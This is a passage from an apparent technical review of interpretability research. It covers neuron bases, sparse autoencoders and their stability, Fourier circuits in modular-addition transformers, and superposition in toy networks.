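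Reconstruction error can't determine which axes to choose, even when the data aren't Gaussian. A linear autoencoder compresses an activation vector h into a shorter list z = Wᵀh and rebuilds it as WWᵀh. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves that replacing W by WQ, for any orthogonal Q, changes the list z but not the rebuilt vector, because WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ. Any linear prediction that can be made from the whole of z can also be made from the rotated list.

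A method for finding a readable basis needs a criterion for choosing among bases, such as sparsity or the effect on the next layer. The Local Interaction Basis uses the effect on the next layer, but this doesn't always determine a unique basis. If changes along two singular vectors affect the next layer equally strongly, any other perpendicular pair in the same plane is an equally valid choice.

### ROTATE: looking for few words

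ROTATE, a method for language models described in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, April 2026), uses the model's vocabulary to decide which directions to prefer. Each neuron in a feed-forward block has weight vectors that determine what it responds to and what it adds to the residual stream. Multiplying such a vector w by the model's unembedding matrix U gives a score for every token (a word or word fragment) in the vocabulary. If the neuron has one clear meaning, a few related tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should score near the average, which makes the kurtosis of the scores high.

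The team checked this idea on neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The median one had a higher kurtosis than about 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers of Llama-2-7B, and 95% in another model, OLMo-7B. A neuron with several meanings might then be a mixture of directions that each have high kurtosis. ROTATE looks for such a direction v = wR by minimising

L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(w, v).

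The first term rewards high kurtosis. The second, one minus the cosine of the angle between v and w, penalizes moving away from the original vector. Without this penalty, the search could drift to a high-kurtosis direction unrelated to the neuron. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Each search gives one direction, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel. A repeated search would tend to find the same direction, so the method masks the tokens with the most extreme scores before each new search. They ran fifty rounds for each weight vector. The method needs no text and never runs the model.

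To test the channels, the researchers asked a language model to describe each one and to write 40 passages that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron responded significantly more strongly to the passages that fitted. They compared the channels with the features of existing sparse autoencoders that aligned best with the same neuron. The table gives the average scores for 100 random neurons in each layer.

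| | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Better of two sparse-autoencoder baselines | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Random baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

ROTATE's scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.71, and those of the two sparse-autoencoder baselines from 0.33 to 0.49. The comparison somewhat favours ROTATE, because the autoencoders had learned to describe the residual stream rather than individual neurons, and because the researchers chose layers whose weights line up well with the vocabulary. Still, the test depends on how the neurons respond to actual text, not only on whether the lists of tokens look coherent. When the team subtracted a channel from a neuron's weights, the neuron lost its response to the matching text but largely kept its other responses. FastICA,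 an established method that also searches for high kurtosis, did no better than chance on Gemma-2.

ROTATE uses its matrix R only as a convenient way to search through directions and, despite its name, doesn't produce a new basis for the network. R is a single reflection, R = I − 2hhᵀ/‖h‖², where h is a learned vector. One reflection is enough to turn w into any other vector of the same length, and the rest of the network stays in its original axes. The method also finds far more directions than a basis could hold. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 feed-forward neurons, so fifty rounds for one weight vector per neuron would give 716,800 channels in a space of 4,096 dimensions. ROTATE describes what individual neurons do, whereas Baker wanted a small set of axes that would make the whole computation simple.

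### Sparse circuits in the original neurons

A new basis is useful only if it improves on the neurons, as many researchers assumed it would. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by using the coordinates that come out of a feed-forward block's output table. They instead used the neurons' activations just before that table, where the basis is privileged.

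Researchers studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the plural noun "managers" is closer to the verb. The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this preference and kept the highest-ranking ones as a circuit. They then set all the other neurons to their average activations and measured how much of the preference remained. They also did the reverse, setting the circuit's neurons to their average activations to see whether the preference disappeared.

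Circuits made of neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of the block's output coordinates. Circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features were somewhat smaller still, until a better way of estimating each neuron's effect made the neuron circuits just as small. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were then enough for near-perfect results on both tests. Neurons also leave nothing out, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations only approximately.

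In another experiment, the team asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced the answer to 257 neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing five of the six groups altered the model's top answer. In most of fifty similar questions, adjusting a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

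Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit, though sparse, still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The main test also used sentences built from four simple templates, with forty held-out pairs for each. The result nevertheless weakens the case for rotating feed-forward neurons, because the rotated axes would have to be much clearer than the neurons to justify the extra dense step that rotation adds.

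### Training a sparse network in the first place

Another option is to make the original axes more readable during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes transformers trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so each neuron or coordinate can affect only a few others. The researchers compared these models with ordinary dense ones that predicted text about equally well, and reduced both to the smallest circuits that could still do a set of simple tasks. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. Disabling a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

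*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this to single weights. In sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually. This wasn't true of dense models, where one weight can have different roles in many circuits.

Sparse models, which must keep most of their weights at zero, are less capable than dense models of the same size. They generally need to be larger or train for longer to match them. The 2026 study describes sparse models as keeping "some language modeling capability". Standard hardware also saves little time when the zeros are scattered through a weight matrix, because it carries out most of the multiplications anyway.

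The more basic limitation is that explaining a sparse model doesn't explain the dense model it replaces. The OpenAI researchers tried to connect the two with "bridges", linear maps between the activations of an existing dense model and those of a sparse one. They trained the sparse model together with the bridges so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers could still predict text well. If a bridge is accurate, a circuit in the sparse model may help explain the dense one, but the bridge becomes part of the explanation and has to be checked too.

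### Whether another run finds the same features

The Local Interaction Basis gave noticeably different results across the five modular-addition networks, which raises the question of how stable such methods are. ROTATE did better on a narrower test. Avrahamy and colleagues report that its searches find the same channels for a given neuron from different starting points. The most detailed evidence on stability concerns sparse autoencoders.

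Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting values. The team counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

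The unstable features often responded to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. They also tended to lie in a smaller region of the activation space, which was much the same in every run. The autoencoders seem to have found the same region but chosen different axes within it, as one would expect if the data didn't determine the rotation there. The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data containing 80 features in general directions and 20 that shared a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but each feature they learned in the plane had only about a one-in-four chance of turning up in another run. This shows that an undetermined rotation can make features unstable, though the researchers don't claim that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

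When the experiment was repeated on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, very few features were stable, yet automatic descriptions of them could still score well. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a feature is real, and stability is a useful second check.

All of these autoencoders described the same model. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested whether features also carry over between separately trained models. The study used a tiny transformer that checks brackets, as well as nine versions of the language model Pythia-70m trained from different random starts. McCann trained an autoencoder on one model, applied it to another's activations, and measured the explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. In most internal layers of Pythia, the score was below zero.

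McCann then looked for the rotation that brought the two models' activations as close together as possible on the same text. After alignment, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, which fits the argument that a residual stream works equally well with any choice of axes. McCann concluded that the models compute the same function in differently rotated coordinates.

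High explained variance is weak evidence that the features are the same. In the bracket model, McCann also gave the autoencoder Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and explained variance was still 0.94 to 0.98. An autoencoder that reconstructs such noise well may do equally well on another model's activations once the two models' main directions of variation are aligned, even if none of its features keeps its meaning.

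A more informative test is whether each feature responds to the same words in both models. Before alignment, the average correlation between a feature's responses in two Pythia models was almost zero. After alignment, it was between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, and between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. The features partly carry over between models, but these figures are too low to support McCann's view that rotation accounts for most of the difference.

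Another of McCann's results seems inconsistent with a random rotation between models. Autoencoders trained separately on two Pythia models learned feature directions that matched with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 before any alignment. If the models' activations differed by a random rotation, their features should point in unrelated directions. In 512 dimensions, even the best match among several thousand unrelated directions would usually have a cosine below 0.2. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random directions and changed little during training, in which case the match is not evidence about the models.

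In a forum post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann notes that nobody has tried the method on models with ten billion parameters or more. McCann would give up the theory if alignment failed to improve reconstruction between two such models. That improvement is fairly safe to predict, because the alignment already minimises the distance between the two sets of activations. A harder test would be to check whether the features respond to the same text.

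## Modular addition: a learned program explained by a few frequencies

The Local Interaction Basis had mixed results on modular addition, but researchers have produced one of their most complete explanations of a network trained on the same task. They noticed periodic patterns in the activations and then used axes that mathematicians already knew, instead of running a general search.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to compute x + y mod 113, the remainder after dividing x + y by 113. The model takes x, y and an equals sign as input and outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 feed-forward ReLU neurons, and a residual stream with 128 coordinates.

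### Rotating the input

The model's embedding table holds a vector of 128 numbers for each input from 0 to 112. Each row lists the values of one coordinate for all 113 inputs. These values look irregular because each row is a sum of several waves.

The Fourier basis separates the waves. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, write it as an explicit matrix B. For 113 inputs, one axis is constant, and each frequency k from 1 to 56 supplies two more, whose entries for the number j are

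√(2/113) · cos(2πkj/113) and √(2/113) · sin(2πkj/113).

That makes 1 + 2 × 56 = 113 axes. They are perpendicular and have length 1, so B is orthogonal and the change of basis is exact.

B acts on the list of possible inputs, whereas Baker's rotations act on neurons and leave the input axes unchanged. B also has a short formula, so it adds almost nothing to the length of the explanation.

Along the Fourier axes, only six of the 56 frequencies had a significant share of the embedding table, and later parts of the model used five of those six: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The neurons needed no rotation, since waves of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation for 433 of the 512 neurons.

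### Adding numbers as angles

For a whole-number frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding places each number x on a circle at the angle wx, with coordinates cos(wx) and sin(wx). Adding 113 to x adds k whole turns, which leaves the point where it was. Adding the angles of two numbers therefore gives the angle of their sum modulo 113.

The model has only the coordinates of the two points, so it has to combine them by multiplication:

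cos(w(x + y)) = cos(wx)cos(wy) − sin(wx)sin(wy)

sin(w(x + y)) = sin(wx)cos(wy) + cos(wx)sin(wy)

Nanda and colleagues found that the attention and feed-forward layers compute these products. The output tables then score each candidate answer c by comparing its angle with the angle of the sum:

cos(w(x + y − c)) = cos(w(x + y))cos(wc) + sin(w(x + y))sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this last step needs only fixed weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

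Take 100 + 50, which leaves 37, and use frequency 14, so that each step from one number to the next is 44.6 degrees. After removing whole turns, 100 lies at 140.2 degrees and 50 at 70.1 degrees. Their coordinates are (−0.768, 0.640) and (0.341, 0.940). The identities give

cos: (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) = −0.864

sin: (0.640)(0.341) + (−0.768)(0.940) = −0.504

The number 37 lies at 210.3 degrees, which has the same coordinates, so its score is 0.864² + 0.504² = 1.

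But 45 scores 0.998. Eight steps of 44.6 degrees come to 356.8 degrees, almost a full turn, so 45 lies next to 37 on this circle. Switching to another single frequency doesn't help. Since 113 is prime, every frequency spreads the 113 numbers over the same 113 positions, and the nearest wrong answers always score 0.998.

However, the wrong answers that score close to the correct one differ for each frequency. The table below gives the scores at all five frequencies, weighted equally for simplicity.

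| Candidate | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer has a total above 2.59. The margin has grown from less than 0.002 to 2.41, so small errors in the weights are much less likely to change the answer.

### Removing frequencies

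The trained model has more than 200,000 weights, but a weighted sum of these five cosine terms explained 95% of the variation in its scores over all inputs. The sum uses only five frequencies and five fitted weights.

The case for the Fourier account rests on the model's internal structure and on what happened when the researchers removed parts of it. Predicting the model's answers alone doesn't establish how it works. The model makes almost no mistakes, so the description "it adds and takes the remainder" also predicts nearly every answer, without mentioning frequencies.

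Nanda and colleagues measured the effect with the loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73. The trained model's loss on test pairs was about 0.00000024. When they deleted every part of the scores that didn't belong to the five key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. Deleting any one of the key frequencies raised it significantly. When they instead removed the ten directions that carry the key frequencies, two for each, from the neuron activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing evenly.

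Four more networks, trained from other random starts, each had three or four key frequencies, which differed from network to network. Keeping only the key frequencies also lowered these networks' losses, and removing those frequencies raised the losses to between 6.5 and 11. The procedure was therefore stable across runs.

The deletion removed a little noise. The 70% fall in the loss was a small improvement in absolute terms, because the original model already assigned the correct answer a probability of about 0.9999998.

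It could make a much larger difference during training. These networks first memorise the training pairs and only later do well on new pairs, a delay known as grokking. The main model had memorised its training pairs by about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but its test loss didn't drop until about epoch 9,400. In between, the loss with only the key frequencies kept was already falling, which showed that the Fourier circuit was forming before test results improved. However, researchers have to finish training before they know which frequencies to keep. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier versions.

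*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports an experiment on plain ReLU networks, without attention, trained on data with so many wrong labels that the networks never learned to generalise. The researchers extracted the positions of the waves in the weights and used them to build idealised networks. These reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 0.40% for the originals, which shows that the original weights contained much of the correct algorithm. However, the idealised networks are replacements for the originals rather than faithful descriptions of them, and the researchers built them knowing what the answer should look like.

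### New pairs from the same table

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. Nanda and colleagues trained the model on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. The test pairs were new, but each number from 0 to 112 would have appeared in dozens of training pairs, so the model filled in the missing entries of a table in which every row and column was already partly filled.

Some of those entries were easier than others because they were mirror images of training pairs. The networks that He and colleagues studied first add the vectors of the two inputs, so 5 + 9 and 9 + 5 are the same input. During memorisation, these networks got the mirror images of their training pairs right and failed on the other test pairs. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied does mark which number came first, and its near-perfect final accuracy included pairs whose mirror images were not in the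 training set. Still, none of the test inputs are out of distribution in the sense used here. The model has no vector for the number 500, and no input can change the divisor to 97. The experiments show that a few frequencies explain the model on its whole domain, but they can't show how such an explanation holds up outside the domain where researchers found it.

### The clock and the pizza

Knowing which axes a network uses isn't enough to determine how it computes with them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers on addition mod 59 and reported two procedures that both begin by placing the numbers on circles. The procedure described above, which they called the clock, needs attention to multiply the coordinates of the two inputs. When they fixed the attention to weight both inputs equally, the network could no longer multiply in this way,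 but it still learned the task.

This network averages the two points instead. The average lies inside the circle, at

cos(w(x − y)/2) · (cos(w(x + y)/2), sin(w(x + y)/2)).

Its direction gives half the angle of the sum, or the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. The feed-forward layer doubles the angle, which removes the ambiguity, and the score for c becomes

|cos(w(x − y)/2)| · cos(w(x + y − c)).

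All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, and the regions nearest each line look like pizza slices.

The extra factor makes the procedure fail when x and y lie opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 is the centre, although the sums differ. Zhong and colleagues tested for this weakness by keeping only one circle in the pizza network's embeddings. Accuracy fell to 32.8%, with the errors concentrated at particular values of x − y. With three circles it was 91.4%, because a pair that lies opposite on one circle usually doesn't on another. The clock network had 100% accuracy with three circles.

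A formula can fit a network's outputs well even when the network uses a different procedure. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) fitted both formulas to the scores of a complete pizza network. The clock formula explained 98% of the variation and the pizza formula 86%. Most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This adds a term proportional to −cos(w(x − y)) · cos(w(x + y − c)), which raises the correct answer's score most when x and y are opposite, where the pizza procedure is weak. Zhong and colleagues had also seen these extra waves, but judged that they matter little to the final predictions. The two findings are compatible if the extra waves mostly widen margins on answers that the network would usually get right anyway.

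### One account for both procedures

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They liken it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and only 10 is in both groups.

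The primes 59 and 113 can't be split into smaller divisions like this, but a frequency can group numbers in a similar way. In the example above, frequency 14 put 29, 45, 21 and 53 close to 37. A neuron with this frequency responds to such a group as a whole. Other frequencies gather different groups around 37, and only 37 is near the centre of all of them. McCracken and colleagues proved that, when frequencies are chosen at random, using a number of them proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is very likely to give a comfortable margin. The number of frequencies in trained clock, pizza and attention-free networks grew in about the same way. Replacing the first-layer neurons with fitted waves also preserved accuracy across many training settings, though later layers of deeper transformers needed a more complicated formula.

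*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, goes further and concludes that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. The team downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues published, one of each kind, grouped the feed-forward neurons by frequency, and looked at the sums entering the ReLU. In both networks, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a filled disc, as expected from the pizza procedure, whereas a clock would have produced a circle.

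This is good evidence that the two networks have similar representations at that stage, but weaker evidence that they run the same program, because Zhong and colleagues had measured differences elsewhere. Keeping only three circles lowered one network's accuracy by almost 9 points and didn't lower the other's. In the pizza network, but not the clock network, small changes to the two inputs had nearly identical effects on the scores. Whether there is one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues call their algorithm an abstract template that different circuits can carry out. The template covers more networks, but predicting which pairs will have a narrow margin in a given network still requires knowing the circuit.

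### Numerical integration in the ReLU layer

Nanda and colleagues described the feed-forward layer's inputs and outputs, but not how its 512 ReLUs compute the outputs from the inputs. Zhong and colleagues ran the layer on every input and confirmed that it doubles the angle. Yip and colleagues worked out why it does so in pizza networks.

Each neuron in a group with the same frequency has its own starting angle φ. Apart from a factor that is the same for the whole group, it computes ReLU(cos(s + φ)), where s = w(x + y)/2 is half the angle of the sum. It then contributes to the score of each candidate c with weight cos(wc + 2φ). The angle in the output weight is almost exactly twice the angle in the input weight, and the starting angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates an integral over all angles:

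∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ, from −π to π.

To evaluate it, substitute θ = s + φ. The second factor becomes cos(2θ + wc − 2s). The ReLU is zero except between θ = −π/2 and π/2, and the sine part of the second factor cancels by symmetry, which leaves

cos(wc − 2s) · ∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ = (2/3) · cos(w(x + y − c)).

This is the score the procedure needs. Each neuron acts as one rectangle in a numerical estimate of the area under a curve. The neuron's angle determines the rectangle's position, and the neuron's weights determine its width.

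For the four frequencies of the main network, the sum over neurons differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues also calculated upper limits on this error of 48% to 70%, using the weights alone and without running the network on every pair. A limit below 100% means the explanation carries information about the layer, but the gap between the limits and the measured errors shows the explanation is incomplete. Errors from neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and the team found no quick way to account for this.

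The account describes most pizza networks well, but not all. The analysis was repeated on 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, each neuron's input and output weights shared a main frequency, except in neurons whose largest component was constant. Within those 100, the approximation errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

He and colleagues found the same doubling of angles in networks without attention, and tested what the nonlinear rule contributes. They trained a ReLU network on addition mod 23, then replaced the ReLU with other functions and changed nothing else. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² and x⁴, but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with x or x³. The ReLU is half of x plus half of |x|, and the contributions of x cancel when the neurons' angles are evenly spread. The network therefore uses the |x| part, which treats positive and negative inputs alike. No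 one could have predicted from the original network's answers alone which replacements would work.

### What made the short description possible

The task has a finite number of inputs, so researchers can check an explanation on every one. Because these networks learn only this task, circuits for other tasks don't complicate the analysis. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis still took a lot of manual work, and that larger models contain more circuits for harder problems.

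The task's exact symmetry matters more. Increasing x by 1 always moves the answer one step around the circle, whatever x and y are. Under such a step, a wave becomes

cos(w(j + 1)) = cos(w)cos(wj) − sin(w)sin(wj),

which is a mixture of the cosine and sine at the same frequency. Waves of different frequencies never mix. A mathematician could therefore have chosen the Fourier basis before anyone trained a network. Handwritten digits have no comparable rule that holds for every image, and so offer no such basis in advance.

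This advance knowledge also shapes the theory of how networks learn the task. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that the analysis by He and colleagues breaks the weights into Fourier waves from the start, and so assumes that these waves are relevant. Waves can solve the problem, but that doesn't explain why training finds them. The study instead tries to derive them from statistics of the training data.

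The task also doesn't determine how short the description will be. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding use every available frequency, which would be 56 for addition mod 113. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, though they don't know why.

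## Features that no single rotated axis can represent

A rotation could gather the five key frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' addition network onto ten of the 128 axes in its residual stream, leaving 118 to spare. The language model GPT-2 small has to represent people, places, topics, grammatical roles and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but a rotation of its 768-coordinate residual stream supplies only 768 axes. Baker's search can succeed completely only if there are no more features than axes and each feature fits on one axis.

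### More features than axes

Superposition gets around the limit by letting features overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of artificial features x into a shorter list h = Wx and then rebuild it as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each feature was zero with a fixed probability, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The smallest case has two features and one hidden number. With W = [1, −1] and no bias b, the hidden number is h = x₁ − x₂, and the network rebuilds x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h).

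| x₁ | x₂ | h | Rebuilt x₁ | Rebuilt x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

A positive h represents the first feature and a negative h the second. In the first two rows, a linear network would reconstruct the absent feature as −0.7 or −0.4, but the ReLU sets these negative values to zero. The network fails only when both features are present and partly cancel.

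How much the cancellation matters depends on how often the features coincide. One reader of Baker's post considered two independent features, each present in 5% of cases. Both are present in only 0.25% of cases (the reader gave 0.025%), so the reader thought it wasteful to give each feature its own neuron. But the problem is more common among the cases where a given feature is present, since the other is also present in 5% of them.

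Sharing the hidden number still greatly reduces the error. If each feature is present with probability p, the average squared error of the shared arrangement, added over both features, is p²/3. Using the hidden number for the first feature alone and always answering zero for the second gives an error of p/3, which is twenty times as large when p is 5%. Answering with the second feature's average instead of zero reduces this error slightly, and dropping that feature is then better than sharing once p exceeds about 57%. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks also switch abruptly between such arrangements as the features become more or less common.

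In the same thread, Baker's readers disagreed about what sharing means. One held that a network with a single detector for dog heads and car fronts treats them as the same thing, and would fail on pictures that contain both. The small example supports only the second claim, because later layers can distinguish the two features by the sign of h but get the wrong answer when both are present.

The trained network arranged five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, as a regular pentagon in two dimensions. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31. If the directions have length 1, an input with only the first feature at strength 1 also gives a reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours. The readings for the other two features are negative, and the ReLU sets them to zero. A negative bias can remove the neighbours' readings too, if the weights are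 longer to compensate. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, the network reconstructs a lone feature of strength 1 correctly, but it outputs 0.28 for a strength of 0.5. Elhage and colleagues found slight negative biases of this kind in their trained networks.

No rotation can align all five directions with the axes. A rotation turns the pentagon as a whole, and since no two of the directions are perpendicular, at most one can lie along an axis. A general invertible matrix can move two of the directions onto the two axes, but the other three remain mixtures of both.

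In superposition, the activation vector is still a weighted sum of fixed directions, h = x₁w₁ + … + x₅w₅, so the five directions and their strengths describe it completely. Recovering the strengths from h is a nonlinear problem, because h's two coordinates can't determine five strengths unless most of them are zero. No rotation can therefore give each of the five features its own axis, but a linear description can represent them all if it uses more directions than there are dimensions.

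Elhage and colleagues also measured how much room each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature with a direction to itself has D = 1. Two opposite features have 1/2 each, and the five in a pentagon have 2/5 each. In networks with 400 features and 30 hidden numbers, many features landed on simple fractions like these. The researchers suspected that such neat geometry was partly a peculiarity of their toy model.

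The number of features a network can store in a given number of dimensions is limited because the features have to be recoverable when several are active together. Elhage and colleagues used results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists from few measurements, to derive that n features need a number of dimensions at least proportional to n · p · log(1/p), where p is the probability that a feature is active. For a fixed p, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, even though the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially. The limit is higher when features are active less often, and lowering p from 5% to 0.1% allows about 22 times as many features.

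### Small circuits sharing one network

Computing with overlapping features is harder than storing them. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute absolute values in superposition, and suggested that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones. A network with hand-written weights shows that this noise can quickly become a problem when the computation has several steps.

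The designers of this network started from many separate small circuits. Each circuit takes a two-dimensional vector and turns it by its own fixed angle θ, once per layer. These rotations are the task the circuits perform and have nothing to do with a change of axes. A circuit should act only when its on-switch α is 1, and should output zero when α is 0. The first coordinate of its output is

ReLU(x₁ cos θ − x₂ sin θ + 2α − 1) − α,

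and the second has the same form. When α = 1, the expression inside the ReLU is the rotated value plus 1. This is never negative for a vector of length 1 or less, so the ReLU leaves it alone and subtracting α gives the rotated value. When α = 0, the −1 inside the ReLU erases any noise smaller than 1. Two more neurons pass the switch to the next layer and reset it to zero if it has drifted up by less than 0.25.

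Each small circuit needs four neurons per layer, so a large layer of 1,000 neurons could hold 250 circuits without any sharing neurons. The designers fitted in 557. They divided the layer into four groups of 250 neurons and spread each small neuron over six large ones in its group, so that an average large neuron served about 13 circuits. No two circuits shared more than one large neuron in any group. To read a small neuron's value, one averages over its six large neurons, which limits the interference from another active circuit to a sixth of that other circuit's value.

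When one circuit was active at a time, all 557 did better than a constant guess for the first two rotations. With two active, all of them did so only for the first rotation, and with three, at least one failed on the first. The average circuit did better than the guess for three or four of the five rotations. The errors grew faster than predicted because noise switched on neurons that should have stayed off, and these produced more noise.

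In theory, a very wide layer of D neurons can hold close to D²/d² circuits of d neurons each, ignoring logarithmic factors, as long as few circuits are active at once. For D = 1,000 and d = 4, this is 62,500 circuits, which together would have as many weights between two layers as the large network does. The actual network held less than one percent of that number. It was built to test a general method and had no layers devoted to correcting errors, so a trained network might do better. Its designers also suspect that language models need fewer separate circuits than one would expect from their abilities. For example, facts with the answer "Paris" could share one set of neurons.

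A rotation can't separate the 557 circuits, because together they have 2,228 values to represent and the layer has only 1,000 axes. But averaging over six neurons, which is a linear operation, approximately recovers each circuit's values while the noise stays small. Someone who knew all 557 sets of neurons could describe the network as a collection of four-neuron programs. Those sets are hard to find from the large network's weights alone.

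### What sparse autoencoders do instead of rotating

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover such overlapping directions from activations. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

z = ReLU(Eh) and ĥ = Dz,

where the columns of D are the directions in its dictionary and z lists their strengths. Training adjusts E and D to make ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of z at zero. On the pentagon network, a dictionary with five columns could give each feature its own entry.

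When there are more directions than dimensions, the same activation vector can be described in more than one way. In the pentagon, for example, the first direction equals 1.62 times the sum of its two neighbours. The autoencoder's training objective favours the description with a single active entry because it is sparser. This is reasonable if features are rare, but it may not match how the network uses the vector. Even among dictionaries that are equally sparse and equally accurate, the data may not single one out, which may be one reason why some features in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 autoencoders changed from run to run.

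A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction is also inexact. In one common design, the training objective includes a penalty proportional to the strengths in z. Suppose a direction has a true strength of 2 and the penalty is 0.5 per unit. The autoencoder then minimises (2 − z)² + 0.5z, which gives z = 1.75, so it underestimates the feature even though it has found the right direction. Other designs keep only the k largest entries, or set entries below a learned threshold to zero. They avoid some of this shrinkage, but they still limit how many directions can be active and leave part of each vector unexplained, and the model may use that part.

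An autoencoder also takes more numbers to describe than a rotation does. A rotation of GPT-2 small's 768 coordinates has 294,528 free parameters, while an autoencoder with 16,384 directions has about 25 million weights, 85 times as many. But an explanation of one circuit may need only a few of those directions.

Finally, researchers have to choose the size of the dictionary, and the features they find can depend on that choice. A small dictionary might have one entry for dogs where a larger one has separate entries for terriers and poodles. If researchers report that the model has a "terrier feature", that result partly reflects the size of their dictionary. This effect is easiest to calculate for features that fill a plane.

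### Features that need a plane

Each frequency in the addition network took two axes, a cosine and a sine. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for similar features in language models trained on ordinary text. They call a multidimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift either splits it into statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or separates it into cases that never overlap, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. A set of dog breeds is an example of the second kind if only one breed is present at a time. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible. Irreducibility here is a statistical property of the feature, unrelated to the length or running time of a program.

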